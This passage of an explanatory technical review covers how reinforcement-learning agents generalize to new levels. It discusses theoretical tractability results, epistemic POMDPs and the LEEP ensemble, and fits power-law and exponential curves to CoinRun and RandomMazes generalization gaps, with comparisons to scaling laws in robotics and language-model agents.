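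Even with enough training levels, an agent may have no practical way to find a policy that works on all of them. *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?* (Malik, Li and Ravikumar, 2021) studies how similar environments have to be for an agent to find such a policy with a reasonable amount of interaction.

One environment is enough if the others are almost identical to it. If the reward for any action differs by at most x between environments, and the probabilities of what happens next differ by at most y, then a policy's return over an episode of H timesteps differs by at most H(x + y). With 100 timesteps and x and y both equal to 0.0001, the difference is at most 0.02.

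Once the differences between environments reach about 1/H, their similarity no longer guarantees efficient learning. Malik and colleagues construct families of environments in which each one is easy to solve and one policy is optimal from the start in all of them, yet any algorithm may need a number of trials that grows exponentially with episode length. The environments form a branching tree of choices, and small differences in reward hide the one route that works everywhere. With two actions and 50 timesteps, the tree has about 10^15 routes. The proof doesn't limit how many environments the algorithm can draw, so a larger training set doesn't solve the problem.

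The exponential cost disappears under a stronger condition, which requires one policy to be nearly optimal from every situation in every environment, including situations it would normally never reach. Each action must also have the same predictable effect everywhere, so that only the rewards differ. The algorithm then builds a plan one timestep at a time. It draws n environments, tries every action in each, estimates the best return still available afterwards, and keeps the action with the highest average. With probability at least 1 − δ, the plan comes within ε of the best possible average return if the estimates are exact, the shared policy is fully optimal, and

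n = (H²/ε²) × ln(2H|A|/δ),

where |A| is the number of actions.

"Modest" here means the number doesn't grow exponentially. For 15 actions, ten timesteps, and ε = δ = 0.05, n is about 350,000. The algorithm draws a fresh sample at every timestep, so it needs about 3.5 million environments in total. For 100 timesteps, the total is about 4.4 billion.

The result also doesn't carry over to Procgen. The algorithm produces a fixed list of actions, which works because the same actions lead to the same places in every environment, but no fixed list could solve a set of different mazes. Malik and colleagues describe their setting as a toy one, several steps from practice. Their work is more useful as a warning that levels can be hard to learn from together even when they look alike and share a solution.

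### The best policy on the training levels may be the wrong one

An agent that finds the best possible policy for its training levels may still have learned the wrong thing for new ones. Ghosh and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. It can look through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95% of the time in every zoo, or read a hand-drawn map, which always shows the right place. After enough practice in its training zoos, it reads their maps perfectly, so it learns to use the map when trained for reward.

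If the robot then reads only 80% of new maps correctly, it scores 1.00 in training and 0.80 in the test, whereas looking through the windows would have scored 0.95 in both. Training in more zoos improves the robot's map reading, and once it reads more than 95% of new maps correctly, using the map becomes the better choice in new zoos too. The best policy for new levels therefore depends on how many levels the agent has trained on.

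The map contains all the information the robot needs, but the robot doesn't know how to read it correctly. Ghosh and colleagues formalize this as the epistemic POMDP. A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent can't see everything that matters, and "epistemic" means that the uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. The training levels rule out some possible versions of the game and leave others open. Each version covers all levels, including unseen ones. At the start of every episode, one version is drawn according to how probable it is given the training experience, and the agent has to play without being told which.

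If the probabilities are right, a policy's average return in this problem equals its expected return at test time. The best policy for new levels is therefore the one with the highest average return across all the versions that are still possible, and it may not be the best policy for any single version.

For example, suppose a game has two equally likely versions, A and B, and the agent has three actions. "Stay" always earns 0. "Switch 1" earns 1 in A and −2 in B, and "switch 2" earns −2 in A and 1 in B. Each switch earns −0.5 on average, so an agent without memory should always stay, even though staying is not the best action in either version. An agent with memory can do better in a long episode by trying one switch, using the reward to identify the version, and then taking the best action for it.

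The researchers also tested the idea on pictures of clothing with ten possible labels. The agent had up to 20 guesses to label each picture correctly and lost a point for each wrong guess. After training on 10,000 pictures, a standard Q-learning agent repeated the same wrong guess until it ran out of guesses. If its first guess on a new picture is right 90% of the time, this strategy loses an average of 2 points per picture. Guessing at random after the first mistake would reduce the average loss to about 0.9 points, and ruling out labels already tried would reduce it to at most 0.9 and usually much less. All three strategies earn the same score on the training pictures, so training doesn't favor the better ones.

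An agent that can't remember its previous guesses should choose each label with a probability proportional to the square root of its likelihood. If one label is 90% likely and another 10%, it should choose them 75% and 25% of the time. This may partly explain why Keshari's Miner agents did much better when they sampled their actions than when they always took the most probable one. But adding the same randomness everywhere isn't a general remedy, because an agent should randomize its actions only in unfamiliar situations.

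LEEP, an ensemble method from Ghosh and colleagues, is designed to do this. It trains four policies on overlapping random samples of the training levels and penalizes each one for departing from their combination. The combined policy gives weight to any action that any of the four favors, so it spreads probability across several actions where they disagree. With 200 training levels, LEEP beat PPO on new levels in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball and matched it in BigFish, and its generalization gap was smaller in all four games. An ensemble without the penalty helped less in Maze.

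The argument explains how a gap can arise even when training works perfectly, but it doesn't give a number of levels. Calculating that number would require knowing how quickly new levels rule out wrong versions of the game, which depends on the game and on what the agent assumes at the start.

### Theory from 2025

Newer theory separates the number of levels from the amount of data on each. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that learn from recordings made in n environments. They bound how far the learned policy falls short of the best single policy on new environments. This shortfall differs from the generalization gap because it doesn't involve the training score.

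The first part of their bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of environments n grows, and the second depends on how well the recordings cover the situations a good policy would meet. More recordings from the same environments can reduce only the second part. This agrees with the Procgen experiments by Mediratta and colleagues, in which the gap narrowed with more levels but stayed about the same with more data from the original 200 levels.

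Wang, Yang and colleagues also give an example in which an offline agent chooses badly because it doesn't know which environment each recording came from. The example has two environments and three actions. The recordings include each of the two outer actions only from the environment where it earns a reward of 1, and the middle action only from the environment where it earns 0. An agent that learns from the merged recordings therefore picks an outer action, but across both environments the outer actions earn an average of 0 and the middle one earns 0.5.

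The researchers suggest this helps explain why behavioral cloning often beat Q-learning methods on Procgen recordings. The example probably overstates the problem for Procgen, because its two environments look identical to the agent, while a Procgen image often reveals which level the agent is in.

*Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) instead uses known structure to train with few environments. It assumes that rewards and movements change smoothly with some measurable property of the environment, such as the weight of a robot's arm. From data at one value, the method estimates what would have happened at nearby values and trains the agent on those estimates as well. Level seeds don't satisfy this assumption, because seeds 41 and 42 can produce unrelated levels. The method might still suit games whose levels differ in something like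 gravity or enemy speed.

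## Fitting a curve to the gap

Researchers can't derive from theory how many levels a particular game needs, but they might be able to estimate it from measurements on small training sets. For example, they could train agents on 100, 500 and 1,000 levels, fit a curve to the gaps, and read off the predicted gap at 16,000 levels. Simple curves predict poorly in CoinRun and RandomMazes because the gap shrinks slowly at first and then much faster. A curve fitted to the small sets can be wrong by a factor of ten or more on the large ones. No published study seems to have fitted a curve to the gap itself, and the closest work fits curves to scores instead.

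### Power laws and straight lines

The usual candidate is a power law,

gap = a · N^(−b),

where N is the number of training levels and a and b are constants estimated from the data. Under a power law, doubling N always removes the same share of the gap. If b is 0.5, that share is about 29%, whether N goes from 100 to 200 or from 10,000 to 20,000.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log(gap) = log(a) − b · log(N),

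which is the equation of a straight line with slope −b. Plotted on axes where equal distances stand for equal ratios, a power law is therefore straight. Any two points determine b:

b = log(gap₁ / gap₂) / log(N₂ / N₁).

With IMPALA-CNN, the CoinRun gap was 32.8 points at 100 levels and 18.9 at 500, so b is log(32.8/18.9) / log(5), or about 0.34. If the power law held, any other pair of points would give roughly the same value.

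Cobbe and colleagues published these gaps without fitting a curve to them. The exponents and predictions below are new calculations from their averages.

| Levels | CoinRun, IMPALA-CNN | CoinRun, Nature-CNN | RandomMazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 500 | 0.34 | 0.11 | Not tested |
| 500 to 1,000 | 0.56 | 0.24 | Not tested |
| 1,000 to 2,000 | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| 2,000 to 4,000 | 1.9 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
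| 4,000 to 8,000 | Too noisy | 1.3 | 0.00 |
| 8,000 to 16,000 | Too noisy | 1.6 | 0.37 |
| 16,000 to 32,000 | Not tested | Not tested | 1.1 |
| 32,000 to 64,000 | Not tested | Not tested | 2.6 |

The exponent changes in every column. It rises more than fivefold for IMPALA-CNN and about fourteenfold for Nature-CNN. In CoinRun-Platforms, it rises from 0.44 between 100 and 400 levels to 1.1 between 400 and 1,600.

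Chance doesn't explain the rise in the exponent. If training and test scores vary independently between repeats, the IMPALA-CNN exponent of 0.34 has a standard error of about 0.02 and the exponent of 1.9 has one of about 0.2. But gaps below about 1 point lie within the spread between repeats. IMPALA-CNN's gap at 8,000 levels is 0.84 points with a standard error of nearly 0.5, so exponents that depend on it are unreliable. The last RandomMazes exponent is also rough, since it depends on a gap of 0.93.

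### Predicting large sets from small ones

A straight line through IMPALA-CNN's gaps at 100 and 1,000 levels gives

gap = 213 · N^(−0.406).

The fitted line predicts a gap of 7.3 points at 4,000 levels and 4.2 at 16,000, but the measured gaps were 1.8 and 0.3. It also predicts that agents need more than 500,000 levels to reduce the gap to 1 point, but the measured gap was already below that at 8,000.

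Fitting the line to more training sets helps only a little. On logarithmic axes, the best straight line through the four smallest sets, from 100 to 2,000 levels, predicts a gap of 5.8 points at 4,000 levels and 2.9 at 16,000. The correlation across those four sets is −0.97, but a high correlation over a short range is weak evidence that the line continues.

An exponential curve is one alternative:

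gap = a · e^(−N/c).

An exponential curve assumes that the gap shrinks by the same fraction each time a fixed number of levels is added, rather than each time the number of levels doubles. The exponential curve through the same two IMPALA-CNN points halves about every 670 levels. The next table compares the two curves, each fitted to the gaps for two small training sets and tested on two larger ones. All gaps are in percentage points.

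| Sweep | Sets used for the fit | Tested at | Power law | Exponential | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, IMPALA-CNN | 100 and 1,000 | 4,000 | 7.3 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| CoinRun, IMPALA-CNN | 100 and 1,000 | 16,000 | 4.2 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| CoinRun, Nature-CNN | 100 and 1,000 | 4,000 | 18.9 | 7.4 | 11.8 |
| CoinRun, Nature-CNN | 100 and 1,000 | 16,000 | 15.4 | 0.1 | 1.7 |
| RandomMazes | 1,000 and 4,000 | 16,000 | 9.6 | 2.4 | 11.7 |
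| RandomMazes | 1,000 and 4,000 | 64,000 | 6.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 |

The power law overestimates the gap in five of the six rows and the exponential underestimates it in all six, though the error in IMPALA-CNN's second row is within the noise. The power law's one exception is due to the plateau in RandomMazes between 4,000 and 8,000 levels. You could use the two curves as a rough range for the gap, but the range is often too wide to be useful, and in one row it doesn't include the measured value.

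Between 500 and 4,000 levels, IMPALA-CNN's gap falls almost exponentially, halving every 900 to 1,100 levels. An exponential through the gaps at 1,000 and 2,000 levels predicts a gap of 2.0 points at 4,000, close to the measured 1.8. But this range excludes the 100-level result, which someone who had trained only on the smaller sets would have had no reason to discard.

Adding a third constant gives a curve between the two:

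gap = a · e^(−(N/c)^k), with k between 0 and 1.

When fitted to Nature-CNN's gaps at 100, 500 and 1,000 levels, the formula predicts a gap of 11.6 points at 4,000 levels and 1.9 at 16,000, both within the noise of the measured values. This agreement is partly luck, because if the measured gap at 1,000 levels had been one standard error (0.4 points) higher, the formula would have predicted 4.1 points at 16,000. The formula does worse with IMPALA-CNN, where it predicts 3.8 points at 4,000 levels, about twice the measured gap.

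More training runs would make such fits more stable, but small gaps need many runs to measure precisely. At 16,000 levels, measuring IMPALA-CNN's gap with a standard error of 0.05 points would take about 200 runs. A fair test should therefore compare a formula's prediction with a gap of several points, which a handful of runs can measure.

### Why the gap doesn't follow a straight line

A power law can't hold at very small level counts. Extended back to a single training level, the IMPALA-CNN line gives a gap of 213 points, but no CoinRun gap can exceed 100. The real curve must flatten as the number of levels falls, and it is already fairly flat at 100 levels.

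With enough training levels, the gap can effectively reach zero, which a power law never does. For example, the gap of the imaginary agent that memorizes mazes of 3 by 3 rooms falls exponentially with the number of training levels, N, because it is proportional to the chance that a test layout is missing from the training set, (1 − 1/192)^N.

CoinRun has no such short list of layouts, but a similar argument might apply to its obstacles. Suppose an agent handles a kind of obstacle only after its training set contains enough examples. Common kinds would then stop contributing to the gap at fewer training levels than rare kinds. The total gap would be a sum of many exponentials with different rates, so it would fall more slowly than a single exponential fitted to its beginning. This matches the CoinRun rows of the table. Nobody seems to have tested the explanation by counting obstacles, and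 it doesn't account for the plateau in RandomMazes.

The fixed training time may also make the curves steeper at large numbers of training levels, because longer training might leave larger gaps there. A fitted curve therefore describes one training length, one network and one game.

### The square-root rate

The simple theoretical bounds shrink in proportion to 1/√N, which is a power law with an exponent of 0.5. With IMPALA-CNN, the measured exponents start below 0.5 and end far above it. This doesn't contradict the theory, because the gap can shrink at any rate as long as it stays below the upper bound.

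The bound is far above the gaps measured in these experiments. With gaps written as fractions instead of percentages, the lowest square-root curve that stays above every measured gap is about 4.2/√N for IMPALA-CNN and 7.6/√N for Nature-CNN in CoinRun, and 14.8/√N for RandomMazes. The bound for a network with 600,000 weights of 32 bits is about 2,580/√N, roughly 170 to 600 times higher than these curves.

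The bound rules out a gap that shrinks more slowly than 1/√N forever, because such a gap would eventually exceed it. But the bound barely constrains the slope for any training set that researchers use. If Nature-CNN's gap had kept shrinking at its initial rate, with an exponent of 0.11, it would have reached the bound only at about 3 billion levels.

### A published fit for Heist

The closest published test uses a curve that can bend. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula that joins several power laws smoothly. With one bend, or "break", it is

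y = a + b · x^(−c₀) · [1 + (x/d)^(1/f)]^(−c₁·f).

Here x is the quantity the researcher increases and y is the measured performance. The curve falls toward a with exponent c₀ when x is well below d, and with exponent c₀ + c₁ when x is well above it. The constant f determines how sharp the change is. This curve could describe the CoinRun gaps, with a small exponent for small training sets and a larger one for large sets. Unlike a plain power law, it can also switch between falling and rising, which is useful for Procgen games whose scores don't change steadily with the number of levels.

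Caballero and colleagues fitted the formula to PPO's scores in Heist, which they took from the plot of Cobbe and colleagues' Procgen sweep. They fitted the curve to scores from the smaller training sets and report that it accurately predicted the held-back scores from larger ones.

This tests the formula on points left out of the fit, but for only one game out of sixteen. The formula also has six constants, so it can pass close to six points whatever the underlying pattern. Because it predicts a score and not the gap, a researcher would need one curve for training scores and another for test scores. When the two curves are close together, a small error in either can be larger than the gap.

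The formula also can't reliably locate a bend that hasn't started to show in the data. In an experiment on adding four-digit numbers, Caballero and colleagues found a sharp break at about 415 training examples, but they could extrapolate accurately only when they had results from sets of at least 720. The bend in CoinRun is more gradual, but Nature-CNN's gaps at 100 and 500 levels still give little indication of how steeply the curve will fall after 4,000.

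### Scaling laws for network size and playing time

Researchers have found more regular laws for other quantities. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, trained networks on the games CoinRun, StarPilot and FruitBot, on a version of the strategy game Dota 2, and on a task of labelling handwritten digits. They varied the number of network parameters, P, and the number of timesteps, E, but not the number of levels.

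Their first obstacle was that game scores don't improve evenly. In StarPilot, an agent needs some skill at aiming and dodging to score 5 or 10 points, but not much more to score 15 or 20. They therefore replaced the score with "intrinsic performance", I, the least computation that any network in the family needs to reach that score. This quantity followed the formula

I^(−β) = (P₀/P)^α + (E₀/E)^γ,

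where P₀, E₀, α, β and γ are fitted constants. If the agent has practically unlimited playing time, only network size limits its performance, and the other way round.

Because this solution converts the score into computation by looking up what trained agents needed, the formula can't predict scores above the highest those agents reached. CoinRun is an exception because the agent either gets the coin or doesn't. Hilton and colleagues found that CoinRun's ratio of failures to successes itself fell roughly as a power of intrinsic performance, with an exponent of 0.40 in easy mode and 0.48 in hard mode.

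The choice of measure matters, but the level-count curve still bends when that ratio is used. A power law through IMPALA-CNN's ratios on new levels at 100 and 1,000 training levels predicts that it will finish 91.2% of new levels after training on 4,000. The agent actually finished 95.9%, so the power law predicts more than twice as many failures as were measured.

Hilton and colleagues caution against relying on the exact exponents, partly because learning curves are noisy and the exponents changed during training. Other work has found power laws in games without levels. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) trained AlphaZero, which learns by playing against itself, on the board games Connect Four and Pentago. Playing strength rose as a power of network size and of computation, with nearly the same exponents in both games.

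*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) fitted laws for performance and for the best network and data sizes, then tested them with 10 to 100 times more computation. The predictions were accurate, but in Craftax, a survival game, the best achievable results didn't follow a single straight line on logarithmic axes throughout training. The researchers therefore argue against expecting a scaling law in every reinforcement learning environment. A line can predict well at first and fail further on, much as the CoinRun lines do.

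### Robots in new rooms

The clearest power laws for variety come from robotics. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) used behavioral cloning to teach a robot arm two tasks, pouring from a bottle and placing a computer mouse on its pad. People recorded demonstrations with hand-held grippers in up to 32 places, with a different object in each. The researchers trained policies on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 of these place-object pairs, then tested them in eight new places with new objects.

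The shortfall from a perfect score, 1 minus the normalized score, fell approximately as a power law in the number of pairs, and also in the number of places or objects alone. It followed no clear power law in the number of demonstrations. More demonstrations raised scores at first, but the scores then levelled off. Similarly, extra recordings of the same Procgen levels helped offline agents little.

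The shortfall includes mistakes the robot would also make in familiar places, so it approximates the generalization gap only if the robot is nearly perfect there. The researchers also let policies with more data train for longer so that all of them could converge, whereas every CoinRun agent trained for the same number of timesteps.

The researchers used the fitted line to predict that the mouse task would need 1,191 pairs to reach a score of 0.99, and left the prediction for later work to check. That number is 37 times the largest set they had tested, and the line was fitted to six points. Extrapolating this far is risky, since a line fitted to CoinRun results was badly wrong after only a fourfold extension.

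If the robot's curve steepens as CoinRun's did, far fewer pairs than estimated will be enough. But if some failures come from the gripper or the camera, the score may never reach 0.99. The researchers considered adding a third constant to the formula to account for such unavoidable errors, but judged that six points were too few to fit it. They confirmed that 32 pairs with 50 demonstrations each gave success rates of about 90% on two new tasks. This result is stronger evidence for their advice on collecting data than for the curve.

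### Language-model agents in new environments

Similar experiments with language models count whole environments, such as a web shop or a code repository with its tools. *Agent-World* (2026) increased the number of training environments from 0 to 1,978 and raised the average score on four sets of tool-use tasks from 18.4% to 38.5%. The largest gains came between 10 and 500 environments, and adding more helped less. By contrast, the CoinRun gap shrank fastest relative to its size after the first thousand levels, but scores and gaps on different scales can't be compared directly.

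He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, fitted a curve. They define the loss L as −log(success rate) on held-out tasks, and model it as

L = K · D^(−α) + L∞,

where D is the number of environments, tasks or attempts per task, and L∞ is the loss that remains however large D becomes. For a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics and code, α was 0.41 for environments, 0.26 for tasks and 0.11 for repeated attempts. As in the CoinRun sweep, the amount of training stayed almost the same as they added environments, so the agent practiced less in each one.

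He and colleagues count an environment as new only if its tools, rules or way of checking answers change, so a game level has no exact equivalent in their scheme. When they changed only the seed or the starting content, the exponent was just 0.07, meaning that doubling the variety removed about 5% of the reducible loss. Levels of one Procgen game share their rules and actions, so they are closer to this last case. Yet new CoinRun levels help far more than an exponent of 0.07 would suggest. One likely reason is that pretraining has already covered much of what a language model could learn from new content, while a CoinRun agent starts from random weights and has to learn what a pit looks like.

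The formula also doesn't fit CoinRun. On logarithmic axes, a power law plus a positive constant flattens as the number of levels grows. If we compute the same loss from IMPALA-CNN's success rate on new levels, the curve gets steeper instead, with the exponent rising from 0.38 between 100 and 500 levels to 1.2 between 2,000 and 4,000.

He and colleagues tested their laws beyond the range of the fit. Using smaller models and budgets, they worked out how to divide a budget four times larger among environments, tasks, attempts and model size. They predicted a success rate of 51.7% for a model with 14 billion parameters, and measured 51.3%. The match is close, but it checks only one combined prediction, so an error elsewhere could have cancelled an error in the curve for environments. Also, only 384 of the 500 environments in the test had distinct structures, because the generator could produce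 no more. The researchers claim only the order of the exponents (environments, then tasks, then repeated attempts), not their exact values.
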